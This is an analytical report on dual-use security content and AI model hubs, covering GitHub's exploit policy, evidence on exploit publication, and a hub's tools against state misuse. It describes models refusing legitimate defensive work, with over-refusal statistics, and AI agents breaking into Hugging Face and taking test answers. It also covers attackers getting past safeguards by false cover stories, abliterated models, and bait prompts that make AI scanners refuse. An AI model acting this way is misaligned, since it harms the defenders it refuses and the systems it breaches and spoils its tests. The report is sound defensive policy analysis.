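GitHub normally leaves dual-use content up, but it may restrict the content in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when attackers are using the site to distribute the code in an ongoing attack. It will usually put the content behind a login, and it removes content only as a last resort. Restrictions are temporary where feasible and apply to one particular copy, so GitHub does not promise to look for others. It also says it will contact the owner where possible.

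Under the new text, GitHub would have had a weaker case for removing Jang's code. He published it as a warning, so it was not in direct support of an attack. GitHub said hackers were exploiting the flaw, but that does not show they were fetching his code from GitHub. The Hacker News (2021) similarly interpreted the revision as allowing exploits unless an active campaign directly incorporates them. If GitHub had found such a campaign, it could still have removed the code outright, because it cannot put a gist behind a login. The policy gives gists as its example of content that GitHub may have to remove.

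Tenable still wanted GitHub to drop every provision for restricting dual-use content, because defenders would lose access during the worst attacks. Dropping them all would leave GitHub unable to act even when malware was downloading a file from its servers thousands of times a day. Requiring a login addresses that problem with little inconvenience to researchers, so the exception seems reasonable as long as GitHub keeps to its terms.

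### How GitHub has used its powers since

GitHub could easily apply the rule to NoName057(16), a pro-Russian hacking group that attacked websites connected with the Czech presidential election in January 2023. The group floods sites with traffic until they stop working, and CyberScoop reported that it pays its most productive volunteers in cryptocurrency. It used GitHub to host DDoSia, the program its volunteers run. Researchers at the security firm SentinelOne reported two accounts, and GitHub disabled them for content that "directly supports unlawful active attack", its spokesperson said in The Record's *Pro-Russia hackers use Telegram, GitHub to attack Czech presidential election*.

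GitHub did not have to make a hard judgement, because the people attacking the websites were also distributing the tool and there was no plausible research purpose. It also did not need to know whether the Russian state was behind the group. GitHub's action had limited effect. *Pro-Russia hacktivist activity continues to target UK organisations*, a notice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the group as still attacking governments and companies in NATO countries, and mentions that it has used websites and repositories besides GitHub.

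A case in 2026 was much less clear. Starting in April, a researcher known as Nightmare-Eclipse or Chaotic Eclipse published exploits for six Windows flaws without giving Microsoft a chance to fix them. The Hacker News (2026) reported that attackers later used three of them and that GitHub took down the researcher's account in May. The researcher moved the code to GitLab, a rival site, which blocked the new account too.

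The argument from harm was stronger in 2026 than in 2021. Jang had published after the patch, when many groups already had exploits. *Microsoft 0-day feud escalates as researcher threatens another exploit dump* (Lyons, 2026) reports that attackers started using the three flaws soon after the researcher published working code, and that three of the other flaws still had no fix in late May. Microsoft's *A shared responsibility* (2026) calls releasing exploit code for unpatched flaws to bad actors "never justifiable" but does not mention the GitHub account.

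GitHub's policy has no such absolute rule. One participant in the 2021 discussion asked what would happen if someone published a complete zero-day exploit. Another replied, in a personal capacity, that the lack of a patch would not by itself count against the author. Closing a whole account also goes well beyond GitHub's normal practice of temporarily restricting a particular piece of content. GitHub may have based the ban on a different rule. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits* described the reasons as unspecified, so the ban does not show how GitHub now interprets the 2021 text.

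GitHub's failure to explain the ban revived the old suspicion about Microsoft, its owner. The researcher accused Microsoft of retaliation and claimed that it had also deleted the account they used to report flaws. Microsoft did not answer questions about this. Dustin Childs, who runs a rival bug-buying programme and once worked in Microsoft security, told Lyons that vendors have duties in disclosure too, and that it was bold of Microsoft to accuse the researcher publicly without showing any of the correspondence. GitHub may have had a good reason for the ban, but because it gave none, people were left to assume that Microsoft had asked for it. Hugging Face could have the same problem under Nvidia.

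Three other users told Indicator, a publication on digital investigations, in 2026 that GitHub had restricted their accounts without warning. One had been compiling links to tools for researching names, email addresses and cryptocurrency wallets. In their cases too, it is unclear which rule GitHub applied. Outsiders will find it hard to assess a promise of notice and appeal when the company does not publish its reasons.

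### Applying the test to models

Under GitHub's test, a hub would keep hosting the weights of a general coding model such as Qwen2.5-Coder, which LAMEHUG used, because programmers had an obvious lawful use for it before the attack. The exception for widespread abuse would not apply, since LAMEHUG never downloaded the weights. If malware started downloading a small model from a hub onto victims' computers, GitHub's approach would be to put that copy behind a login until the attack ended.

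An abliterated copy sold as a hacking tool is harder to judge. The missing refusals do not prove a malicious purpose, because companies hire testers to attack their own systems, and those testers may want a model that will write an exploit on request. Under GitHub's wording, the dual-use purpose can be implicit. An advertisement promising buyers easy access to other people's networks is good evidence against an innocent purpose, but the ban applies only if the model also directly supports an attack. The seller offers a general tool to anyone who pays, whereas Hanley's example was a repository built for use against a specific victim.

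On a strict reading, the hub would leave the copy up until somebody connected it or its seller to a real attack. That seems too lenient towards a seller who openly advertises to criminals. A hub could add a separate rule against marketing a model for crime and enforce it by reading the model's page. But the seller could get round this by uploading the same file under a neutral name and advertising it elsewhere.

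The test's answer is clearest when live malware is calling a hosted endpoint, the address at which a running model accepts requests. GitHub forbids using its service as attack infrastructure, for example to manage control servers. The hosted model that LAMEHUG used did part of a control server's job, because it supplied the commands that infected computers ran. The provider could block the accounts responsible and leave the model available to everyone else. It would also need to tell the owners of any stolen tokens why their access had stopped and how to restore it.

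GitHub treats its services differently depending on whether people mainly use them to study code or to run it. It considers npm, its registry of ready-made JavaScript packages, a place for installing and running code, "and not for research". A model hub could make the same distinction between its repositories and its inference servers, and allow a researcher to publish a model that the hub would not run for the public.

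GitHub's list of technical harms is a poor match for what state actors do with hosted models. LAMEHUG copied documents, which security companies often count as "data loss". In the ordinary sense, though, a ministry that still has its files has not lost them, and on that reading much espionage falls outside the ban. CopyCop's fake news sites and an army's use of a model to process intelligence fall outside it on any reading. The word "unlawful" is also ambiguous, because an intelligence agency's hacking may be legal at home and a crime in the victim's country, and GitHub does not specify whose law counts. A hub that wants to cover state operations would have to write its own list of harms. It would also need separate rules on who may have an account, which GitHub has under sanctions law.

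The policy's preference for temporary restrictions depends on exploits becoming less useful as people install patches. Once most Exchange servers had the patch, Jang's code was of little use to attackers, and GitHub could allow it back with little risk. The same thing is happening to the 2026 exploits. CPO Magazine reports that Microsoft has since patched most of those flaws, although attackers used some heavily in the meantime. Some owners never update, so an exploit never becomes completely useless, but a delay of a few weeks can still protect many people.

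Patching software does not end a general model's usefulness to attackers. The model will write phishing emails or search stolen documents just as well next year, and a capable one can look for new flaws after people have fixed the old ones. A hub that put such a model behind a login during an attack would have no obvious date for lifting the restriction. It could wait until the campaign ended, but the model would be equally useful for the next one. In practice, the hub would have to choose between leaving the model open and restricting it indefinitely, a choice GitHub's policy tries to avoid.

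A model's purpose is also much harder to determine from its file than an exploit's. An experienced reviewer can read an exploit's source code and tell which software it attacks and what happens if it works, but nobody can tell from a file of weights what the uploader intended. Staff can test whether the model will write malware, but a model made for professional security testers should do that too. Staff therefore have to rely on the model's name, its description and whatever outsiders report about the people using it.

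## Do restrictions on dual-use tools hurt defenders more than attackers?

Publishing an exploit before there is a patch probably helps attackers more than defenders, but defenders make good use of exploits published later. The evidence therefore only partly supports GitHub's critics, who argued in 2021 that removing exploit code would mainly hurt defenders because attackers would find it elsewhere. With AI models, the clearest harm to defenders so far has come from hosted services that refused legitimate work.

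### What happens after someone publishes an exploit

Most software flaws never get a public exploit, and those that do usually get one quickly. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) covers 75,807 entries in the CVE list, the international catalogue of known software flaws. About 4% had a public exploit within a year. The median exploit appeared after two days, although a few very late ones raised the mean to 91 days. A site that wants to hold back an exploit while people patch therefore has to decide within days.

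Attackers are seven times as likely to use a flaw if it has a public exploit, according to *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 1*, a report by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, and Kenna Security, which sells patch-management software. Detected attacks also rose fivefold after exploit code was published. But researchers and attackers both prefer flaws that are easy to exploit in widely used software, so exploits and attacks would be correlated even if no attacker read a published exploit. Sometimes the attack comes first and prompts a researcher to write the exploit.

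Later volumes looked at whether the exploit came out before or after the patch. Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020) covers 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers had used. Attackers were ahead of defenders for about 9 of the 15 months studied, and for 12 of the 15 when the exploit came out before the patch. Kenna Security's press release *Responsible Exposure?* offered the innocent explanation that exploit code may help antivirus companies write detection signatures, so victims notice attacks sooner.

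Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* tested that explanation on nearly 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. It used patching records from almost 500 organisations and attack detections from sources including the firewall maker Fortinet. When the exploit came out before the patch, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier. Defenders did not seem to benefit. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix these flaws, compared with 53 when the patch came first, and detection signatures tended to arrive later too. Less than 0.2% of detected attack activity fell on the day a signature came out, so new signatures were not simply revealing attacks already under way.

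The analysts wrote that they had ruled out every other explanation, but they had tested only two. They also timed attacks from the day of the patch, which makes attacks look early whenever a patch is late. Suppose attackers start using two flaws 60 days after each becomes public. One flaw is patched the day it becomes public, and the other 90 days later. Attacks then start 60 days after the first patch but 30 days before the second, although the attackers did the same thing in both cases. The comparison of fixing times has a similar problem, since nobody can install a patch that does not exist yet.

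I don't put much weight on the 98-day figure, but the general conclusion is still plausible. Before a patch exists, an attacker can use a published exploit immediately, while most defenders can only try to block it.

The same volume reports that, among flaws used in attacks, those with public exploit code saw almost 15 times as much attack activity as the rest, across six times as many organisations. For flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, the ratio was nearly 30. Comparing flaws of one type is better, but still does not account for how widely people use the software.

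Unreliable exploitation dates make all such research harder. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, found exploitation dates for 3,756 flaws in data at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. For 2,401 of them, the date was only the day a catalogue listed the flaw as exploited. In their first measurement, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates exploits were published, which a data collector had mislabelled. In those records, attacks would have appeared to begin on the day an exploit came out. Cyentia and Kenna defined exploitation mainly by security sensor detections, so they probably avoided this particular mistake.

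A newer study weakens the evidence for a link between published exploits and attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave some large American firms early access to Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release, and the firms began to disclose many more flaws in their own products. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that the number of these firms' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to other large firms outside China. Mosk found no change in the number that attackers used, perhaps because attackers have limited time and pick only the most rewarding flaws. However, attacks on new flaws are so rare that the study could rule out a doubling but not a moderate rise.

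Mosk also looked at flaws in these firms' products from before the programme. Of the flaws that attackers exploited, 57% were already under attack when the firm disclosed them. An exploit published after disclosure cannot have started those attacks, though it could have helped other groups join in.

Defenders can also use public exploits to detect attacks. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh and colleagues, 2026) studied 45 flaws, 37 of which eventually got a public detection rule, a pattern that monitoring software looks for in a server's logs. In 33 cases the exploit was public before the rule, by a median of 22 days. The paper's program, Encore, reads an exploit without running it and writes detection rules from it. These rules picked up attacks on 43 of the 45 flaws, in logs produced with different exploit code. They detected the exploit itself for 12 flaws and, for the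 others, flagged requests to the vulnerable part of a site, which an analyst would still have to check.

Matt Graeber suggested in 2021 that researchers keep exploits private and publish only defensive advice. Ordinary flaw descriptions would be a poor substitute for the exploits, since they contained just 5 of the 136 specific values, such as file paths, in Encore's rules. Researchers could add the missing values to their advice, but that would reveal much of the exploit.

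Skilled attackers can also work out a flaw from its fix, even if the exploit stays private. According to *PoCEvolve* (2026), which covers about 27,000 flaws with fixes on GitHub, developers had written the fix before the flaw's official disclosure in 97% of cases, by a median of 18 days. As with ProxyLogon, delaying an exploit's release therefore probably slows less skilled attackers most.

It seems reasonable for a site to hold back a working exploit until a patch is available, and perhaps for a few weeks afterwards. Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security recommended something similar, praising Google's Project Zero for giving organisations an extra 30 days to patch before it publishes full details. None of this research supports removing exploits permanently, since defenders can still use them to write and test detection rules after most people have patched.

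### The refusals of July 2026

A hosted model can also hinder defenders by refusing to help. This happened to Hugging Face after two of OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems between 9 and 13 July 2026. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). No state was behind the intrusion. OpenAI had been testing the models, which took the answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, from Hugging Face's database.

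Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. The company's security team wanted AI to reconstruct the timeline, separate real damage from decoys and identify which credentials the intruder had touched. The team first tried leading commercial models through their hosted services. These were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The safeguards blocked the requests because they were full of real attack commands and exploit code.

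Hugging Face complained that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". That is hard to do from the text alone, because an attacker whose break-in had failed could paste in the same kind of log, claim to be investigating the break-in and ask what went wrong. To tell the two apart, the provider has to know something about the customer.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 already refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate was 34.3% for requests to analyse malware and 43.8% for requests to make a system harder to attack.

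Telling the models that the work was authorised made them more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the rest. Removing the authorisation from the same prompts lowered their refusal rate to 13.7%. Attackers also claim to have permission, so the models may have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign.

Those models are now old, and their refusal rates are a poor guide to current ones. But the problem remains. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) says that the safeguards on the company's generally available models "block most cyber work".

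Hugging Face's team finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu had released less than a month earlier. They ran it on Hugging Face's own servers, so the attacker's data and the credentials in it never left the company. The work took hours, and the team said it would usually take days. Fortune (2026) observed that the choice of a Chinese model got more attention than the break-in.

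The team does not seem to have needed an abliterated model, meaning one altered to remove refusals. Hugging Face named the ordinary GLM-5.2, and noze identified the exact version as Nvidia's compressed one. Compression saves memory and is not a way of removing refusals. The incident is therefore good evidence that defenders benefit from stock open weights, whether as released or compressed, but not that they need abliterated ones.

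The team also did not need the model that was best at hacking. Mosk reports that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 on ExploitBench, a US government test of building working exploits, while Mythos Preview scored 57.2. A model can evidently be much worse than another at attacking software and still be good enough to read an attacker's logs.

Those who favour tighter restrictions can reasonably reply that this was one incident, at a company with unusually skilled staff and the hardware to run a large model. Many victims have neither. Hugging Face's business also depends on open models, so it had reason to stress their advantages. The providers had misjudged a customer, and they could correct that by checking who their customers are, without anyone publishing an unrestricted model that attackers could also download and no one could recall. Hugging Face estimated that doing without AI would have delayed it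 by days. That is serious during an attack, but it has to be weighed against what attackers would do with the same model.

Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

I think the reply successfully rebuts the idea that every unrestricted model should be public, but it is a weaker argument against unmodified open-weight models. Even if a provider had verified Hugging Face as a customer, the team would still have had to send stolen credentials to an outside company during a break-in.

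### Verified access for defenders

Verified access already existed in July. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) had launched a scheme in February that let individuals prove their identity through an automated check. In April, OpenAI began expanding the scheme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. These users could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less security work and can examine compiled software for signs of malware. That sounds close to what Hugging Face needed. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a move from restricting what models do towards checking who uses them.

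Anthropic had its own verification programme by then too. Hugging Face did not mention in its disclosure whether it had applied to either company.

Both companies have since gone further. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for vetted security teams. Every level includes its most capable models, with filters that block less. OpenAI followed in November with GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and patching flaws. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that OpenAI trained the model to be more cautious about what users intend. More caution could mean more wrongful refusals, or fewer if the model judges intent better. Repeating Campbell's test on vetted accounts would be a good way to find out.

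The best evidence that such programmes help comes from Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic gave out Mythos Preview in April. Mosk compared 13 participating firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Over the next six months, the participants' disclosures of flaws more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms', an increase of about 36 flaws per firm each month. Flaws found by the participants' own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32, and the firms fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

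The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Against 26 other large firms outside China, the rise is roughly 40%, and this estimate is less certain. The comparison ends in May because some of those firms may have received the model in June. There is no sign yet of fewer attacks. Attackers exploited a smaller share of the participants' flaws, but mainly because the firms were disclosing many flaws that attackers had not been using.

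Still, Glasswing is good evidence that defenders can benefit from a powerful model without anyone releasing its weights. It does not show whether a wider release would have helped them more. It also covers only finding flaws in one's own products, so we cannot assume vetted access works equally well for investigating a break-in.

Anthropic chose the participants, starting with 12 launch partners and more than 40 unnamed organisations and adding roughly 150 in June. Many defenders got no access, including independent researchers, whom companies pay for each flaw they report. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and found that those who had worked only on the participants' software reported 57% fewer flaws there afterwards, though part of that drop may continue an earlier trend. But these researchers reported more flaws in other companies' products, where they were not competing with the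 model.

Excluding Chinese firms may also affect people outside China. According to Mosk, the Chinese products that attackers exploit are mostly routers and cameras, which they combine into large networks of infected devices. If a router maker cannot use the best tools to find flaws in its products, its customers are exposed, and so is anyone attacked through the infected routers.

Even defenders who have access to a model can lose it suddenly. In June 2026, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after announcing them, because the US government had barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers that officials had approved, at the government's request, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*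 (O'Brien, 2026). A French hospital that relied on one of these models could have lost it in the middle of an incident, while a model already on the hospital's own servers would have kept working.

Money is another barrier. *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that OpenAI offered defenders $1 billion in credits in September, which suggests that price was keeping some of them out. Small organisations may also lack the staff to act on what a model finds. Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* thought that fixing flaws was now the main bottleneck.

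### Which defenders need which access

Different defenders need different things, so a restriction that barely affects one group could stop another from working. The table gives my reading of the evidence.

| Defender | Access needed | Restrictions that would do little harm | Restrictions that would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators handling stolen credentials or live attack code | Stock open weights on their own servers | A login for downloads; takedown of abliterated copies | Takedown of capable stock models; approval that takes days |
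| Companies looking for flaws in their own software | A strong hosted model with fewer refusals | Identity checks; keeping the strongest weights private | Exclusion by country or size |
| Engineers writing detection rules | Exploit code soon after the patch | A wait until the patch is out; a free login | Permanent removal |
| Professionals whom companies pay to attack their systems | A vetted hosted service, or abliterated weights if the client's data must stay in-house | Identity checks | A ban on all models that will write exploits |
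| Independent researchers and small organisations | Stock open weights; affordable hosted service | A login for downloads | Approval only for large or well-known organisations |

The case for abliterated weights is the least certain. Some defenders will run into refusals even with stock weights, since Meta's Llama 3.3, the open-weight model in Campbell and colleagues' test, refused 6.6% of the students' prompts. But a capable security team can cheaply remove a model's refusals and keep the result private. If a hub required an identity check for abliterated models, professional testers would lose little, and so would skilled attackers, who can also remove refusals themselves. The check would mostly affect people who cannot, including students and petty criminals.

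Defenders also have to be able to complete a check quickly or in advance. The intruder moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, when a hub or a small model maker may have nobody at work to approve a request. A security team that already had permission or the weights could start straight away.

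## What can a hub do about models it runs on its own servers?

A hub that runs a model can cut off a user in the middle of an operation, but it first has to identify the user. It often does so with help from an outsider, such as a security firm that has found access keys inside malware. Searching for state operators among millions of ordinary users is much less effective, because the operators are few and their requests often look harmless. Vetting customers, filtering prompts and keeping records can all help, but they cost money or reduce users' privacy, and a well-funded operator can evade most of them.

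### Identity checks and rate limits

An identity check ties an account to a person or company. The provider might ask for a phone number, a company registration or a photograph of a passport. A payment card can also lead investigators to whoever pays. Many inference providers ask free users for none of these. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026) found that most of the large ones have a permanent free tier that requires only a disposable email address. Hugging Face's free accounts do not need a card either.

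State agencies are better placed than most criminals to pass an identity check, because they can issue real passports and set up front companies. Others can buy help, and Google Threat Intelligence Group found sellers on underground forums advertising deepfakes for getting past identity checks. Fishbein describes middlemen who accept cryptocurrency and pay the provider themselves, so the provider's records lead only to the middleman. Someone using a stolen access key avoids the check altogether, because the provider has already vetted the key's owner.

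Some providers take the customer's word. Atlas Cloud's *Acceptable Use Policy*, for example, has customers declare that they are not in a country under comprehensive US sanctions. This declaration may have legal effect, but it will not stop an operator who is willing to lie.

Checking every customer's identity would also deter honest users and leave the hub with millions of identity documents to protect. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed credentials and moved into internal clusters (Waizel, 2026), so a hub cannot assume those documents would stay safe. Requiring identification only from customers who want high-volume access or models with fewer safeguards would be more proportionate.

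A rate limit caps how many requests an account may send in a given time. Providers use it mainly to control costs, and it requires little personal information because the provider only has to count requests. Hugging Face limits free accounts' requests over five-minute windows, according to Fishbein. Such a limit hinders someone trying to produce thousands of fake news articles from one account.

The obvious way around it is to use more accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that one China-linked group had tried to use software that automatically registers premium accounts and then cancels them. Another group pooled accounts from several AI companies behind a relay, a server that passes on requests and hides who sent them. Google recommends looking for these relays' network traces. That could expose many linked accounts at once, but honest developers use relays too,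 so a provider would need more evidence before closing the accounts.

Malware may also need very few requests. In 2025 Google found PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that used Gemini to rewrite its own code and so avoid antivirus software. One version was designed to do this once an hour, which is too rarely for any practical rate limit to catch.

### Screening prompts and outputs

Screening software checks a prompt before the model answers it, and sometimes checks the answer too. It is often a smaller model trained to recognise certain kinds of request. If a request looks dangerous enough, the provider can block it or pass it to a person for review. Screening adds computing costs to every request and exposes confidential material from people who have done nothing wrong to software and occasionally to staff.

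There is some evidence that strict screening works. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The hackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, which have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do such work. But Fable only came out in June, so attackers had less time to try it, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse. The safeguards also block a lot of legitimate security work.

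Looser filters are easier to get past by lying about the purpose of a request. Google describes a China-linked group that asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the group had already broken into. Gemini declined to give details, but helped after the group claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition. Google noted that a real competitor could have innocently asked the same questions, so the filter could not have told the two apart from the text alone.

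Sometimes a malicious prompt contains nothing that a filter would flag. PROMPTSPY, a spying program for Android phones, sends Gemini a description of the victim's screen, prompts it to work out where the buttons are, and then presses them.

Attackers have also started to target screening software. Some malware described in a Google report, summarised in SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. These were probably meant to make an AI scanner refuse to read the file before it reached the malicious code. Attackers could try the same on a prompt filter, so a provider should treat a refusal by its screening model as a reason to look more closely.

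Hugging Face's security notes for its routing service cover encryption and log retention but do not mention screening. Cloudflare, whose gateway passes companies' requests to model providers, lets customers choose whether to turn on screening. Optional screening helps a company supervise its own staff and software, but an attacker with an account would leave it off.

### Why blanket monitoring mostly finds innocent people

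Even a very good detector would be wrong about most of the accounts it flagged if a hub ran it on everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of the 18 million users Huang reported for Hugging Face are accounts belonging to state operators, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 180 state operators' accounts and about 18,000 others.

The detector would find 180 of the 200 operators. It would also flag about 18,000 innocent accounts, which is 0.1% of nearly 18 million. Only about 1% of the flagged accounts would belong to state operators. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each flagged account, the work would take more than 4,500 hours. If the hub closed the accounts without a review, it would cut off about 100 innocent users for every state operator.

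A real detector would probably do worse. Anthropic says a hacker's sophistication is no longer a reliable clue to who they are, because AI now lets individuals run campaigns that used to need a skilled team. A detector might therefore find hackers without being able to tell which ones worked for a state. If the operators use stolen keys, the flagged accounts belong to the people they stole from.

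Improving the detector would help only if false alarms became extremely rare. For half its flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent account in 100,000. Narrowing the search is more realistic. Suppose a security firm's report points to 20,000 accounts that used a particular relay, and 100 of them belong to state operators. The existing detector would flag 90 of the operators and about 20 other users, so more than 80% of its flags would be right.

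A hub should therefore not close accounts just because a detector has flagged them. The case against filtering individual requests is weaker, because wrongly blocking one answer does much less harm than wrongly closing an account, and the hub does not have to determine whether the user is a spy.

### What providers record

Many inference providers advertise that they keep no prompts, as Hugging Face does for its routing service. An engineer at Lambda, an American cloud company, wrote in the company forum thread *Inference API Privacy* that Lambda does not log or store prompts or answers, and that it encrypts them in its systems so that nobody can view them. In *Best uncensored AI models 2026*, Featherless makes a similar promise about prompts sent through its API.

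Cloudflare's gateway does the opposite by default. Its logs can include the prompt, the response, the model provider and the time, according to Cloudflare's *Logging*. A setting introduced in Cloudflare's *Log AI Gateway request metadata without storing payloads* (2026) leaves out the text but still records details such as the model, cost and duration. The logs are useful to an honest customer investigating a problem, but whoever sends the request controls the setting, so an attacker could leave out the text, which is the most revealing part.

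Providers can learn a lot from prompts. Anthropic described in detail how a Russian-speaking espionage operator, whose activity matched public reports on the group Midnight Blizzard, used Claude against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operator's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. Anthropic could hardly have learned this from billing records. But access to the prompts did not let Anthropic stop the operator before it had used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

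Records stored for safety can also leak. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a fault in a program that companies use to manage requests to several AI providers. If a company's own safety screening tool returned the whole request, the program could copy the company's access keys into its logs in plain text, where administrators and anyone with access to the monitoring system could read them.

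A hub could record each request's account, time, model and network address, and keep these for a few months without keeping the text. This would be especially useful against malware that sends requests from victims' computers, because the network addresses point to the victims. The hub could pass the addresses to a national cyber agency, which could warn the affected organisations. Hugging Face's 30-day routing logs contain no user data, so they may be of little use for this. Hugging Face records network addresses elsewhere, but it is unclear whether they include the addresses that inference requests come from.

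Network addresses are personal information too, and governments may demand them once a hub has them. But they reveal much less than a user's conversations. If the hub later receives a credible report about certain accounts, it could start saving prompts only for those accounts.

### Revoking access keys

A provider can revoke an access key, or token, by marking it invalid, so the next request using it fails. This takes almost no effort and does not require the provider to read any prompts.

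In *LABScon25 Replay*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro called built-in keys a basic flaw in much of the malware that relies on language models. They searched a year of files on VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, and found more than 7,000 files with over 6,000 different keys. According to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, most of these were accidental leaks unrelated to any attack. Developers often leave a key in an app by mistake.

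Finding a key in a file therefore does not prove that anyone has misused it. But if analysts take apart a program that steals documents and find that it uses the key to request its commands, someone has almost certainly misused the key. Its owner may still be innocent, because the attackers could have stolen it. The hub can be nearly certain that it should revoke the key, even if it never learns who was behind the attack. By comparison, only 1% of the flags in the monitoring example were correct.

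Mistakes also do less harm. A leaked key is unsafe even if nobody has misused it yet, so the hub should revoke it anyway. The owner's app may stop working until they create a new key, but they keep their account and files.

Providers may already cancel many exposed keys automatically. Fishbein collected 647 keys from files on VirusTotal, about 11% of them for Hugging Face, and found that roughly 99.5% no longer worked. The few that still worked were all for Google's Gemini. Fishbein suspects that providers scan VirusTotal for their own keys and cancel them. That is plausible, but many of the files were old, so some owners had probably replaced the keys themselves.

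Attackers can do a lot of damage with a stolen key before anyone reports it. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a target's AI keys and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To the provider, this would at first have looked like normal use by the customer. Keys that expire automatically would shorten this kind of abuse, although developers would have to replace them more often.

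Attackers are also preparing for their keys to be revoked. PROMPTSPY's operators can send the malware new Gemini keys through the channel they use to control infected phones, so if Google revokes one key, they can replace it without reinfecting the phone. Revoking a key then interrupts them only briefly unless investigators also take down the control channel or keep finding the new keys.

### Refusing to run a model

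A hub can refuse to run a model even if it lets people download it. The obvious candidates are abliterated models, which have been modified to refuse fewer requests. Several companies now sell hosted access to them.

In September 2026, Abliteration AI, a startup in Palo Alto, was selling access to an altered version of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the startup advertises the model for offensive hacking and security testing. The model still will not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Customers cannot download the weights. The service was still available in late October, when LiteLLM checked its prices.

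Abliteration AI keeps very little that could help an investigator. Its *Data Handling at abliteration.ai* lists the records it keeps as token counts (a measure of how much text a customer has processed), times, error codes and billing details, but no prompts or answers. The company also does not require standard identity verification. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that the company has not "yet" introduced robust checks, which suggests it might. But Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that the company considers identity checks a poor way to separate legitimate users from abusers and worries that they would shut out smaller firms.

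The company does offer some controls. *Security & Privacy at abliteration.ai* mentions rate limits and anomaly detection, but it lists anomaly detection alongside uptime monitoring, so the main purpose may be to spot technical faults. Business customers can also add a "Policy Gateway", which applies their own rules to requests and keeps an audit record. That could stop a bank's employee from misusing the model, but not a customer who wanted to misuse it, because the customer writes the rules.

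There is a reasonable case for selling such a model. The company argues in *Developer-Controlled Security AI* that refusals break automated security tests and that a provider can change its filters without warning. Its co-founder, known as Devon, told TechCrunch that defenders need to model attackers to move quickly, SC Media reported. Some security firms agree, while others prefer to retrain existing models for the purpose. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called it "alarming" that US companies could sell dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

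Testers may well need a model that does not refuse, and their clients may insist that nobody stores the prompts. But a company that offers both without checking identities will have little evidence to work from if a customer commits a crime. Verifying customers would be the easiest fix, since the company would not have to change the model or its privacy promise. It would not reliably keep out a state agency, but it would make casual misuse harder and give investigators a lead.

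Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, similarly suggests in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* that inference providers are well placed to carry out "proportionate due diligence" on customers who run altered models on a large scale. He also points out that the largest open-weight models are too big for an individual to run at home, an obstacle that hosted services remove. Refusing to host these models would therefore affect individuals and small groups most.

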